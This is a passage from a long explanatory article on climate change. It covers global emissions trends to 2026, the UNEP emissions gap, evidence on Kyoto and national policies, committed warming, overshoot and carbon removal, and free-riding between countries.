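| 1965 | Warning to the US president | 11.2 | 6.4 | 17.6 |
| 1990 | Base year for the convention and Kyoto | 22.5 | 5.8 | 28.4 |
| 2005 | Toronto deadline; Kyoto in force | 29.2 | 5.9 | 35.1 |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | 34.7 | 6.5 | 41.2 |
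| 2026 | Projection | 38.2 | 5.1 | 43.3 |

The first four rows come from Open Climate Data and the last from the Global Carbon Project, the research network that compiles the yearly carbon budget. The parts do not always add up because of rounding. According to Carbon Brief, past fossil emissions are about 0.3 Gt a year higher in the 2026 budget than in the previous edition, because researchers now think cement reabsorbs less CO2. This revision makes the increase since 2015 slightly smaller than it looks here.

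Countries' promises have not yet brought global emissions down. Fossil emissions are 70% above their 1990 level, and total emissions rose from 42.8 Gt in 2025 to 43.3 Gt in 2026. But emissions have grown more slowly since 2015, at 0.3% a year compared with 1.7% before.

Part of that slowdown came from land use rather than energy. Since 2015, annual fossil emissions have risen by just over 3 Gt, but a fall of about 1.4 Gt in emissions from cleared and burned land has offset more than a third of that rise. Fossil emissions alone have grown by roughly 0.8% a year since 2015, about half their earlier rate, which is a smaller slowdown than in total emissions.

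Land-use emissions are also the least certain part of the total. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) puts them at 4.4 Gt for 2025, give or take about 2.6 Gt. Fossil emissions are set to fall by 0.4% in 2026, with a range from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%. The increase that takes the 2026 total to a record comes entirely from land, where a strong El Niño has dried out South-East Asia and peat is burning. Carbon Brief reports that the total would have dropped to about 42.6 Gt if land-use emissions had stayed at their 2025 level.

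Including methane and other gases, global emissions in 2025 were 58.4 GtCO2e, 0.1 Gt less than in 2024. That drop is far too small to show that emissions have peaked. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 Gt, while 124 others raised theirs by 7.2 Gt, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reproduces the UN Environment Programme's summary.

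### The gap between the pledges and the goal

Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the national pledges with the cuts needed to meet the temperature goal. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), the October 2026 edition found that emissions would fall by 11% to 15% between 2025 and 2035 if countries fully carried out their pledges. Emissions would have to fall by 45%, three times the top of that range, to follow the path with the smallest overshoot of 1.5°C that UNEP still considers possible.

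The pledges would leave global emissions in 2035 about 16 GtCO2e above that path, even if poorer countries received all the help their promises depend on. Measured against the previous year's path, the gap would have been 25 GtCO2e. Rogelj warns against taking the smaller number as progress. The gap shrank because the old path to 1.5°C is no longer possible and UNEP had to replace it with one that allows more warming.

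Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports UNEP's estimates that warming this century would reach 2.6°C if countries met their commitments and 2.8°C under current policies. Warming has a two-in-three chance of staying below these levels. Climate Action Tracker, which reports the middle of the range, estimates 2.6°C for the 2030 and 2035 targets and 2.7°C for current policies.

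The two estimates are close, so most of the shortfall arises because countries promised too little, and less of it because they are failing to keep their promises. If every country met its targets for 2030 and 2035, warming would be only 0.1°C or 0.2°C lower. If they also met every long-term net-zero target, Rogelj estimates that warming would be 2.1°C. The net-zero targets mostly fall due around the middle of the century, when few of the politicians who set them will be in office.

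### Did Kyoto lower emissions?

Measuring a treaty's effect requires estimating what would have happened without it. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr tried this for Kyoto in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (2012), using data on 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. Simply comparing countries that joined with those that didn't would mislead, because governments that already expected their emissions to fall may have been keener to sign. Aichele and Felbermayr therefore used membership of the International Criminal Court as a stand-in for a country's general willingness to join treaties, because the court has no direct connection with emissions.

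One study found that an emissions limit under the Kyoto Protocol lowered a country's domestic emissions by about 7% but did not lower its carbon footprint, which counts the emissions from producing everything its people consume. Countries with limits imported more goods, and producing those goods emitted CO2 abroad. If this is right, Kyoto shifted emissions to other countries and did little to reduce the global total.

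Nada Maamoun also found a cut of about 7% in *The Kyoto protocol: Empirical evidence of a hidden success* (2019), using a different method. The paper compares each country that had a limit with a composite of countries without limits, built so that its emissions match the real country's before the treaty. Any difference afterwards counts as the treaty's effect. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler used a similar method in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* (2017) and found very little sign of an effect among the major emitters.

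The estimates differ partly because it is hard to build a good comparison for each country. No mix of countries without Kyoto limits closely resembles Germany or Japan, and a small change in how the mix is chosen can produce a different result. An average over many countries can also show an effect that is too small to detect in any one of them. The favourable estimates deserve some weight because two quite different methods gave similar results. But they cover only emissions inside each country's borders, so the objection about imports still stands.

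Even a full 7% reduction would have lowered global fossil emissions by only about 1.75%, because the countries with limits produced roughly a quarter of those emissions by 2012. At the growth rates of the time, rising emissions in the rest of the world would have offset that in about a year.

Kyoto may have mattered more through the laws it prompted. The EU set up its carbon market in 2005, partly to meet its Kyoto limit. Power stations and factories need a permit for each tonne of CO2 they emit, and the number of permits shrinks over time. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin (2020), in *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*, estimate that the market prevented more than a billion tonnes of emissions, or 3.8% of the EU's total, between 2008 and 2016.

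### Which national policies worked?

Annika Stechemesser and colleagues made the broadest attempt to answer this in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (2024). They studied 1,500 policies that 41 countries introduced between 1998 and 2022. They first used a machine-learning method to search for sudden drops in emissions from electricity, industry, buildings and transport that economic growth, population and the trend in other countries could not explain. Then they checked which policies had come in at about the same time.

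Researchers found 63 large drops in emissions that they could link to policy, totaling between 0.6 and 1.8 Gt of CO2. Most followed a combination of measures. Bans and subsidies worked much better when governments also put a price on carbon, through a tax or a permit market, than they did alone.

Many of the 63 drops in emissions followed several policies at once, so more than 63 of the 1,500 policies may have worked. The method also detects only large, sudden changes. It would miss a building code that makes each year's new houses slightly more efficient, although such a code might cut emissions a lot over thirty years. The drops it did find over two decades add up to less than three weeks of the world's current emissions.

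The United Kingdom's greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 were about 54% below their 1990 level, and the country closed its last coal power station that September. Climate policy caused only part of this fall. In the 1990s the newly privatised electricity companies switched from coal to North Sea gas because it was cheaper, and some heavy industry shut down or moved abroad. By 2008 emissions had already fallen by about a fifth. That year Parliament passed the Climate Change Act, which sets legal limits on emissions for each five-year period, and emissions then fell roughly twice as fast as before.

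From 2013 the British government charged power companies a tax on top of the European carbon price, which made coal more expensive to burn than gas. *Carbon pricing and power sector decarbonization* (Leroutier, 2022) estimates, using the synthetic control method, that the tax lowered the sector's annual emissions by an average of 20% to 26% between 2013 and 2017. This part of the response lag was unusually short because existing gas plants could quickly replace coal plants.

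Britain has been one of the most successful large economies at cutting emissions. In its best stretch, since 2008, they have fallen by about 3.5% a year. UNEP's path with the smallest overshoot requires the whole world to cut emissions by 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2035, within a range of 3.4% to 8.7%, so Britain's rate is just inside the slow end. The British figure also excludes emissions from imports. The country's carbon footprint, which includes them, is larger than its domestic emissions and has fallen less.

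### Cheaper panels and batteries

Between 2010 and 2023, the average cost of electricity from large new solar plants fell by around 90%, and the price of batteries fell by about as much. People now buy solar panels and batteries even in countries with hardly any climate policy, because they save money.

According to Carbon Brief's summary of a 2026 article in *Nature Climate Change*, Corinne Le Quéré and colleagues estimate that the growth of solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offsets about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. Half of these avoided emissions are in China, according to the Global Carbon Project. If demand kept growing at the same rate, the yearly additions of solar, wind and electric vehicles would have to be 50% larger to hold fossil emissions level, and larger still to reduce them.

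Climate Action Tracker reports the more hopeful finding that clean electricity met all the growth in world electricity demand in 2025. Both findings can be true because most energy use is not electric. A new steelworks or petrol car adds to demand for fuel however many solar panels a country installs. Climate Action Tracker still thinks emissions could be close to a peak, and Le Quéré says that if progress accelerates further, emissions could start to fall within a few years. Le Quéré's colleague Glen Peters, of the Norwegian climate institute CICERO, is more cautious and says the changes so far do not guarantee a peak.

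Cheap solar power is hard to separate from policy, because policy caused much of the fall in its price. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly a fifth each time the total number ever produced has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%. For most of the period in which prices fell, panels were too expensive to sell without government support. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, other countries copied it, and China subsidised the factories. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, attribute around 60% of the price fall between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market.

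Studies like Stechemesser's miss this effect almost completely. If a German subsidy lowers the price of a solar panel that someone in Pakistan installs fifteen years later, the resulting drop in emissions doesn't appear in Germany in the year of the law. A comparison between the two countries would even make the German policy look less effective, because emissions also fell in Pakistan. The subsidies may have saved more CO2 than any treaty, but nobody has measured this directly, and any estimate depends on an assumption about how cheap the panels would have become without them.

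### Wars, slumps and oil shocks

Emissions sometimes fall because of a supply shock rather than policy or technology. In 2026 the Iran conflict closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers carry much of the world's oil, and the Global Carbon Project expects emissions from oil to drop by 1.9%. Oil accounts for about a third of fossil CO2, so this drop alone would lower total fossil emissions by around 0.6%. The total is expected to fall by only 0.4%, so without the shock it would probably have risen slightly.

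The United States also shows, on a smaller scale, that a single year's emissions are a poor guide to a government's policy. Its emissions are set to fall by 1.3% in 2026, the year it left the Paris Agreement and repealed the basis for its own climate rules. The Global Carbon Project explains that coal use jumped in 2025, when gas was expensive and the winter was cold, and has now come down again.

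The world's fossil emissions fell in earlier shocks, but the falls did not last. The table, calculated from Open Climate Data's figures, shows the size of each fall and when emissions passed their old peak.

| Shock | Fall in fossil emissions | Old peak passed in |
|---|---|---|
| First oil crisis, 1973–75 | 0.5% | 1976 |
| Second oil crisis and recession, 1979–82 | 4% | 1985 |
| Soviet collapse, 1991–92 | 3% | 1995 |
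| Financial crisis, 2008–09 | 2% | 2010 |
| Covid pandemic, 2019–20 | 5% | 2022 |

A shock can still change the trend if people respond by buying different equipment. Fossil emissions grew by about 5% a year from 1965 to 1973 and by 1.5% a year from 1973 to 2000. Expensive oil led to smaller cars, better insulation and, in France, a large nuclear programme, though slower economic growth also held emissions down. The closure of the strait could similarly lead more people to buy electric cars. Oil emissions in 2027 and 2028 will be a better indication of whether it has than those in 2026.

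### The fall in projected warming

Supporters of the Paris Agreement usually cite the fall in warming forecasts. Around the time of the Paris conference, Climate Action Tracker expected the policies then in place to lead to about 3.6°C of warming by 2100, and it now expects 2.7°C. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports UNEP's view that the agreement played a key role in lowering such projections.

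A 0.9°C drop in projected warming corresponds to about 2,000 Gt of CO2, or 46 years of emissions at today's rate, using the IPCC's rule of 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt. The Paris Agreement can't be credited with all of that drop. Part of it came from solar panels and wind turbines, which spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts of 2015, and part came from changes in how warming is forecast. UNEP's estimate for current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, and UNEP says that some of this improvement was due to new methods.

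Most of the improvement is several years old. Climate Action Tracker says climate action has essentially stalled for five years, with progress in some countries cancelling out reversals in others, and its estimate of warming under current policies has risen slightly from 2.6°C. The 2,000 Gt is what people are now expected to avoid emitting over the rest of the century, and nearly all of that reduction has yet to happen.

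## How much warming is already committed when countries act?

Those forecasts depend on what people do over the coming decades, but some further warming may be unavoidable even if countries cut emissions as fast as they can. Researchers call this committed warming, and they use the term for at least four different things. Some estimate how much the world would warm if the amount of CO2 in the air stayed constant. Others assume that emissions stop completely, or that today's power plants and cars run until they wear out. Still others look at slow or hidden changes, such as melting ice sheets. The estimates range from roughly zero to several degrees, so someone who confuses them can easily conclude that cutting emissions is pointless.

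### If CO2 stayed at today's level

Extra CO2 traps heat, so the Earth takes in more energy than it sends back to space. Most of the surplus warms the ocean. The deep ocean takes centuries to warm, and until it does, it draws heat away from the surface and holds the temperature down.

If the CO2 concentration stayed at its current level, the surface would keep warming as the ocean slowly warmed. CO2 is 54% above its pre-industrial level, which, at 3°C per doubling, should eventually cause 3 × log2(1.54), or about 1.9°C, of warming. By the rule of 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt, the CO2 that people have emitted so far has caused about 1.2°C. Most of the remaining 0.7°C or so would take centuries to appear.

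The IPCC's 2007 report featured this kind of commitment prominently, with the world expected to warm by about another 0.1°C per decade even if greenhouse gases and aerosols had stayed at their 2000 levels. MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues explain in *Is there warming in the pipeline?* (2020) that many people attributed this warming to past emissions, when it comes mainly from future ones. The CO2 concentration can stay constant only if people keep emitting enough to replace what land and ocean absorb, which would at first be around 21 Gt of CO2 a year.

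### If emissions stopped

The zero emissions commitment is the change in global temperature after CO2 emissions stop completely. It differs from the constant-concentration estimate because the amount of CO2 in the air starts to fall:

1. Land and ocean go on absorbing CO2, because the air still holds more of it than they are in balance with.
2. With less CO2 in the air, less heat gets trapped, which cools the surface.
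3. Meanwhile the deep ocean warms up and draws less heat away from the surface, which warms it.
4. The temperature rises or falls depending on which effect is larger.

MacDougall and colleagues write this as an energy balance, which in simplified form is λ × ΔT = H − C(ocean) − C(land). Here ΔT is the temperature change since emissions stopped, H is the fall in the ocean's heat uptake, and λ is the extra heat the planet sheds for each degree of warming. The two C terms are the reductions in trapped heat as the ocean and land absorb carbon. If the CO2 concentration stays constant, both C terms are zero and only the warming from H remains.

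To estimate the size of these terms, the researchers compared 18 climate models. In each simulation, atmospheric CO2 rose by 1% a year until emissions totalled about 3,670 Gt of CO2, over a third more than people have emitted, and then emissions stopped at once. Other greenhouse gases, aerosols and land use stayed at pre-industrial levels throughout, so the experiment isolates the effect of CO2.

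In the next 50 years, the CO2 concentration fell in every model, by between 52 and 91 parts per million. The temperature fell by 0.07°C on average, though individual models ranged from 0.36°C of cooling to 0.29°C of warming. Some models repeated the experiment with total emissions of 2,750 Gt, close to what people have emitted so far. They cooled by 0.03°C on average, with almost as wide a range.

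The spread matters because carbon budgets usually assume that the zero emissions commitment is zero. By the warming-per-tonne rule, 0.3°C corresponds to about 670 Gt of CO2, more than four times the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C. If the least favourable models are right, the world has already used up that budget.

Nine models also ran a version in which emissions rose and fell gradually over a century. The final temperature was about the same as when emissions stopped suddenly after reaching the same total. This supports the idea that a delay causes damage by adding more CO2, and that the timing of the emissions matters little in the long run.

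### The estimates since 2020

In the 2020 experiment, CO2 rose by a fixed percentage each year, so emissions unrealistically kept growing until the moment they stopped, when they were well above today's. *flat10MIP* (Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues, 2025) instead held emissions at 36.7 Gt of CO2 a year, close to the present rate, for a century before stopping them. The temperature changes after emissions stopped were on average 30% smaller, both in models that warmed and in those that cooled.

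*Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment* (Sanderson, Sandstad and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects in ten models. Fifty years after emissions stop, the ocean's delayed warming adds about 0.22°C and the absorption of CO2 takes away about 0.23°C. Eight models cooled slightly and two warmed, one of them by 0.33°C.

This close match appears to be a coincidence. Models with a large ocean effect do not tend to have a large carbon effect, so the uncertainties in the two add up instead of cancelling. The average across models is near zero, but the true value could be some way above or below it.

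Warming may also continue after emissions stop if the world is hotter by then. In preliminary results from *State Dependence of Zero Emissions Commitment (ZEC) in Multi-Model TIPMIP Simulations*, Gibbs, Jones and colleagues (2026) found close to zero further temperature change when emissions stopped at up to 2°C of warming. At higher levels, results varied more between models, and most showed further warming. If that holds up, countries that wait too long will no longer be able to count on warming stopping roughly when emissions do.

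### Hansen's larger number

James Hansen and colleagues gave a much higher figure in *Global warming in the pipeline* (2023). They estimated that today's greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by 10°C, or by 8°C if today's aerosols also stayed in the air. These figures assume that concentrations stay the same for thousands of years, while ice sheets melt and the darker land and water beneath them absorb more sunlight. They wrote that this warming is not "committed", and that a rapid end to emissions would prevent most of it.

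So part of the apparent conflict with the near-zero estimates comes from answering a different question, but researchers also disagree about how strongly the climate responds to CO2. Hansen's group estimated that doubling CO2 would cause 4.8°C of warming, give or take 1.2°C, whereas the IPCC's best estimate is 3°C. The group's figure rests largely on how cold the last ice age was, since a colder ice age implies a more sensitive climate. They took the ice age to have been about 7°C colder than the present era. Jessica Tierney and colleagues had found a difference of about 6°C in *Glacial cooling and climate sensitivity revisited* (2020), which gave them 3.4°C of warming from doubled CO2.

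Some newer evidence favours Hansen's side. Sanderson and colleagues cite research on uneven ocean warming, which suggests that recent decades understate how much the world would eventually warm at a given CO2 level. But they find that this matters less once emissions stop, because CO2 is absorbed from the atmosphere. If the share of eventual warming that has already appeared were 10% smaller, the committed warming at constant concentrations would grow by about 0.5°C, but the temperature 50 years after emissions stop would be only about 0.05°C higher.

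The 2020 comparison supports the same conclusion. Three of its models had a sensitivity above 5°C. After emissions stopped, one warmed by 0.28°C, while the other two cooled by 0.13°C and 0.31°C. A high sensitivity would matter mainly if emissions continued, because each further tonne could then cause more warming than the usual rule implies.

### Power plants, cars and factories

Emissions cannot stop overnight in practice, because people own so much equipment that burns fuel. Suppose a coal plant opened in 2010, emits 4 million tonnes of CO2 a year and runs for 40 years. In 2018 it has 32 years left and will emit another 128 million tonnes. Adding up such figures for every power plant, factory, vehicle and boiler gives the emissions that existing equipment commits the world to.

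In *Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure* (2010), Steven Davis, Ken Caldeira and Damon Matthews made the first global estimate of the CO2 that existing energy infrastructure would emit over its remaining life, about 496 Gt. They concluded that the most threatening sources of emissions had yet to be built. People built many of them over the following years. Dan Tong and colleagues repeated the estimate for equipment in use in 2018 and found 658 Gt, in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5°C climate target* (2019). Power plants then planned or under construction would add another 188 Gt.

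More than half of the 658 Gt would come from electricity generation, and 41% from China. Chinese coal plants were little more than a decade old on average, compared with around four decades in the United States, so they had many more years left to run.

The title of another study from the same year, *Current fossil fuel infrastructure does not yet commit us to 1.5°C warming*, seems to contradict this. Christopher Smith and colleagues calculated a 64% chance of staying below 1.5°C if, from the end of 2018, people replaced every worn-out machine with one that emits no CO2. The carbon budget for 1.5°C was then about 420 to 580 Gt, close enough to the equipment total that the answer depends on the assumptions.

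That is no longer true. The world has emitted well over 300 Gt of fossil CO2 since the start of 2018. Even if all of it had come from the equipment that Tong's group counted, and nobody had added to that equipment since, it would still emit over 300 Gt more, which is more than twice the remaining budget for 1.5°C.

Kelly Trout and colleagues later estimated in *Existing fossil fuel extraction would warm the world beyond 1.5°C* (2022) that oil fields, gas fields and coal mines already operating or under construction hold enough fuel to emit 936 Gt of CO2. This total overlaps with the earlier one because the plants burn fuel from these fields and mines, so adding the two would count some CO2 twice.

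This commitment is economic, and owners can break it. Britain closed coal plants that could have run for longer, and utilities can run a plant less before they close it. Tong's group found that the total could be from 226 to 1,479 Gt, depending on how long the equipment lasts and how heavily people use it. However, early closure wastes money already spent and requires a replacement. Mechanics, fuel suppliers and local tax revenues also come to depend on the old equipment. This is lock-in, in which equipment, skills and institutions built around an activity make leaving it slow and costly.

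658 Gt of CO2 would cause about 0.3°C of warming under the warming-per-tonne rule, several times the average zero emissions commitment in any of these experiments. Warming responds slowly to climate policy mainly because of the machines people have already bought, and only slightly because of the physics of CO2.

### Warming behind the haze

More warming is committed because sulphate aerosols, which mask some of the warming from greenhouse gases, stay in the air for only days or weeks. When a power company closes a coal plant, the cooling from the plant's sulphates disappears almost at once, while the CO2 it has emitted remains. The IPCC estimated in 2021 that aerosols and some smaller human influences were cooling the world by between 0°C and 0.8°C. Ending all fossil fuel use would expose much of the masked warming within a few years.

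Some of the warming that sulphur pollution had masked has already appeared. China has cut its sulphur pollution by about three-quarters since the early 2010s to protect people's health. Bjørn Samset and colleagues estimated in *East Asian aerosol cleanup has likely contributed to the recent acceleration in global warming* (2025) that this and similar measures in the region had added about 0.07°C to global warming.

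Hansen's group thinks the hidden warming is larger than most researchers do. Its main evidence comes from a 2020 rule that greatly reduced the sulphur in ships' fuel. The group estimates that the rule added about 0.5 watts of heating per square metre, whereas most other published estimates are between 0.1 and 0.2. Shipping routes cover only part of the ocean, and the clouds over them vary a great deal from year to year, so it is hard to tell from satellite data which estimate is right.

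A decline in other greenhouse gases would offset part of the revealed warming. Methane breaks down after about a decade, and leaks from coal mines and gas wells would stop when fossil fuel use did. According to MacDougall and colleagues, ending all emissions would therefore cause some initial warming from the loss of aerosols, followed by gradual cooling as the other gases declined. The amounts of warming and cooling depend on which emissions people stop first. For example, closing a country's coal plants while its gas wells still leak would cause the initial warming without the later cooling.

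### Seas that keep rising

Sea level responds much more slowly than air temperature. Water expands as it warms, and the heat takes centuries to reach the deep ocean. Ice sheets also take centuries or longer to adjust to a warmer climate. So the sea keeps rising long after the temperature stops rising. In its 2021 report, the IPCC projected a rise of 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming peaks at 1.5°C, and 2 to 6 metres if it peaks at 2°C.

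These ranges are wide because researchers do not know at what temperature the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica would start an irreversible retreat. Stopping emissions today would barely slow sea-level rise over the next few decades. The benefit would go to people living on the coast in 2200 and later, who would have more time to move or build defences.

### When would a cut become visible?

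A tonne of CO2 has its full effect on temperature fairly soon after it is emitted. In *Maximum warming occurs about one decade after a carbon dioxide emission* (2014), Katharine Ricke and Ken Caldeira combined results from many carbon-cycle and climate models. They found a median delay of 10.1 years between an emission and its maximum warming, with a 90% range of 6.6 to 30.7 years. Kirsten Zickfeld and Tyler Herrington replied in 2015 that the delay grows with the amount emitted and can exceed a century for very large amounts, though most of the warming still comes early. On either account, avoiding a tonne of emissions today benefits people who are already alive.

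That benefit takes much longer to appear in the temperature record. If the world cut its emissions by 5% a year from now on, after ten years it would have emitted about 100 Gt less than at a constant 43.3 Gt a year, avoiding about 0.05°C of warming. After 20 years the difference would be about 340 Gt, or 0.15°C. A single El Niño can raise the global temperature by that much in one year, so for two decades a sceptic could point to natural variation and deny that the cuts had had any effect.

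Samset, Jan Fuglestvedt and Marianne Lund studied this problem more carefully in *Delayed emergence of a global temperature response after emission mitigation* (2020). They ran many climate simulations with different random variations to find the year in which emission cuts would make a detectable difference to global temperature. If CO2 emissions had fallen by 5% a year from 2020, the difference would have been detectable around 2044. If they had stopped entirely in 2020, it would still have taken until about 2033. For most other pollutants, even ending emissions completely would probably have made no detectable difference before the middle of the century.

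Such studies compare outcomes with those in a world that nobody can observe. People would see temperatures keep rising until net emissions reach zero. On the path that UNEP now treats as the most ambitious one possible, the world nearly halves its emissions in ten years, and the temperature still rises until about 2050. Even if a government took office in 2027 and did everything right, the world would be warmer at each of the next five or so elections. If it closed coal plants first, the loss of aerosols could speed up warming for a while.

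This gives politicians little reason to expect thanks. Some evidence suggests that voters neglect benefits of this kind. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US counties over several presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief money after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about 15 dollars of later damage. Floods and storms are more familiar than CO2, so voters may neglect the benefits of climate policy even more. However, the result comes from one country, and the data cannot show why people voted as they did.

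Some results of climate policy appear within one term of office, so politicians can campaign on them. Air gets cleaner soon after a coal plant closes, a heat pump or solar panel can lower a household's bills, and emissions statistics come out every year. But these are side effects or intermediate steps. A filter on the plant's chimney, for example, would also clean the air without cutting any CO2.

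### Going past 1.5°C and coming back

UNEP's October 2026 report calls exceeding 1.5°C "imminent and unavoidable", according to Carbon Brief, and then considers how to keep the overshoot small.

The most ambitious path that UNEP still considers possible has a two-in-three chance of keeping peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C, and about an even chance of then bringing warming back to 1.5°C by 2100. A year earlier, the corresponding peak was 1.6°C, according to Rogelj. The new path requires total greenhouse gas emissions to fall 18% below their 2025 level by 2030 and 69% by 2040, and net CO2 emissions to reach zero around 2050. It also assumes that the cuts began in 2025, but CO2 emissions reached a new record in 2026.

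Returning to 1.5°C depends on removing CO2 from the air. UNEP estimates that this would take roughly 320 Gt of removal over the century, and says it is uncertain whether so much can be removed (summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair, 2026). By the warming-per-tonne rule, removing 320 Gt would lower the temperature by only about 0.14°C, less than the 0.2–0.3°C needed to get from a peak of 1.7–1.8°C back to 1.5°C. Some of this gap arises because warming has a two-in-three chance of staying within the peak figures but only an even chance of returning to 1.5°C, so the middle estimate for the peak is below 1.7–1.8°C. Falling methane emissions could also provide some of the cooling.

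The removal averages a little over 4 Gt a year through 2100. Machines and other novel methods now remove about 2 million tonnes a year, so they would have to grow roughly two-thousandfold to do it alone. New forests absorb nearly 2 Gt a year by the Global Carbon Project's figures, but deforestation releases about twice as much. According to PBS, UNEP estimated in a separate September 2026 report on overshoot that planting trees could lower global temperature by at most a tenth of a degree.

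According to Argus Media's *World to exceed 1.5°C rise in 'next few years': UN* (2026), that report also found that carbon removal is unlikely to reverse more than a few tenths of a degree of warming this century, even with optimistic growth. If warming reached 2.1°C, the level Rogelj expects if countries keep all their promises, returning to 1.5°C by 2100 would probably be impossible.

The climate may also cool less in response to removal than planners expect. The steady-emissions experiments of 2025 followed a century of emissions with a gradual switch to removal. Two of the three simple climate models that the IPCC used in its last assessment cooled more than any of the detailed models. Thawing permafrost also releases greenhouse gases, which increases the amount that people have to remove, according to the UK government's *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways annex 1*.

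*Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (2024) considers the possibility that warming exceeds the middle estimate. To guard against this, the world would need the capacity to remove several hundred gigatonnes more CO2 than a typical plan includes. The paper concludes that nobody can be confident of bringing temperatures down on the expected schedule.

### What a return would undo

If the global temperature did come down, many harms would ease. Heatwaves would become less frequent and less severe, because they follow the average temperature closely. Heavy rain would weaken too, since cooler air holds less water vapour. The sea would keep rising, but more slowly than if the temperature had stayed at its peak. So returning to 1.5°C would be better than staying at 1.8°C, though never exceeding 1.5°C would be better still.

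Glaciers would recover only over centuries. In *Irreversible glacier change and trough water for centuries after overshooting 1.5°C* (2025), Lilian Schuster and colleagues simulated warming that peaks at 3°C around 2150 and returns to 1.5°C by 2300. In 2500, the world's glaciers had still lost 11% more ice than if warming had stopped at 1.5°C. As they regrew, they held back water that would otherwise have flowed into rivers, so people downstream would get less water just as the climate improved. A peak at 1.8°C would have a much smaller effect.

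Some parts of the climate system might not recover at all. As an ice sheet melts, it loses height, which exposes its surface to warmer air and speeds up the melting. Past a certain point, the melting can continue even after the world has cooled. The Amazon rainforest and the Atlantic currents that carry heat to Europe may have similar thresholds. The risk of crossing them grows with how far and how long temperatures overshoot, according to IIASA, an Austrian research institute whose scientists contributed to the September report.

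Tessa Möller, Annika Högner and colleagues estimated this risk in *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* (2024), using a simple model of four systems: the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Atlantic circulation and the Amazon. If the world followed current policies for the rest of this century and later returned to below 1.5°C, the chance of losing at least one of them by 2300 was 45%. The range was wide, from 23% to 71%, because the thresholds are so uncertain. The risk rose with each additional 0.1°C of overshoot, and rose much faster once peak warming exceeded 2°C.

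## Did free-riding between countries cause the delay?

If an ice sheet collapses, the sea rises on every coast, whichever country burned the coal. All countries would gain from preventing this, but each would gain more if the others did the work. Economists call this a collective-action problem. A country free-rides when it benefits from other countries' emissions cuts without sharing the cost. Many economists regard free-riding as the main reason for the slow response to CO2.

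In 1965, the year of Revelle's warning, the economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that a large group often fails to provide something all its members want, because each member pays the full cost of its own contribution and gets only a fraction of the benefit. He allowed for exceptions: one member may gain so much that it is willing to provide the good alone, or the group may be able to reward members who contribute and punish those who don't. A national government can tax its citizens to build a sea wall, but no world government can tax countries, and a treaty binds only the countries that join it.

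### Ten countries and a treaty

Scott Barrett analyzed how free-riding affects treaties in *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements* (1994). In a simple version, each of ten equal countries can cut its emissions at a cost of 3.5, and every cut gives each country a benefit of 1.

In a group of ten countries, one that cuts emissions alone pays 3.5 and gets back 1, so it loses 2.5 and does not cut. If all ten cut, each pays 3.5 and gets back 10, for a net gain of 6.5.

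| Countries that cut | Each of them nets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

Suppose some of the countries form a group that cuts emissions only when doing so leaves its members better off. The group needs at least four members, because three would lose 0.5 each. No country leaves a group of four, because the other three would stop cutting and it would get 0 instead of 0.5. No country joins it either, because an outsider already gets 4 and would get only 1.5 as the fifth member. Larger groups lose members for the same reason. A country that leaves a group of five goes from 1.5 to 4, because the other four keep cutting.

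The only stable treaty has four member countries, and the world gets 26 of a possible 65. Countries outside it do eight times as well as the members.

Lower costs do not solve the problem. If a cut cost only 1.5, two countries would be enough to make a group worthwhile, and the world would gain 17 of a possible 85. If it cost 8.5, nine countries would join, but there would be only 15 to gain. Barrett concluded that treaties attract many members mainly when they achieve little beyond what countries would do anyway. He found much the same when countries play the game repeatedly. They can then punish a defector by polluting more, but they also hurt themselves.

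The group of four holds together only if each member expects the other three to stop cutting when it leaves. If they would keep cutting anyway, each member could get 3 instead of 0.5 by leaving, and the treaty would collapse. The theory of stable treaties therefore assumes that governments react to what other governments do, and researchers can check whether they do.

### Benefits that arrive later

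The example also assumes that costs and benefits come at the same time. In climate policy, today's voters and taxpayers pay much of the cost, but most of the benefit goes to people who are now children or not yet born.

Economists handle this with a discount rate, which shrinks a future benefit by a fixed percentage for each year of waiting. If the benefit of 1 in the example arrives after 30 years, a rate of 4% makes it worth 1/1.04^30 today, or about 0.31. Ten cuts would then give each country 3.1 for a cost of 3.5, so even a world government would refuse the deal. At 1.4%, close to the rate that the economist Nicholas Stern used in a 2006 review for the British government, the same benefit is worth 0.66, and ten cuts would give each country 6.6, more than the cost.

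The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2006) that the problem between generations is harder than the one between countries. Two governments can bargain because each has something to offer the other, but people born in 2080 can neither reward nor punish voters in 2026. Slow action is therefore weak evidence of free-riding between countries, because impatient voters could cause it even if there were only one country.

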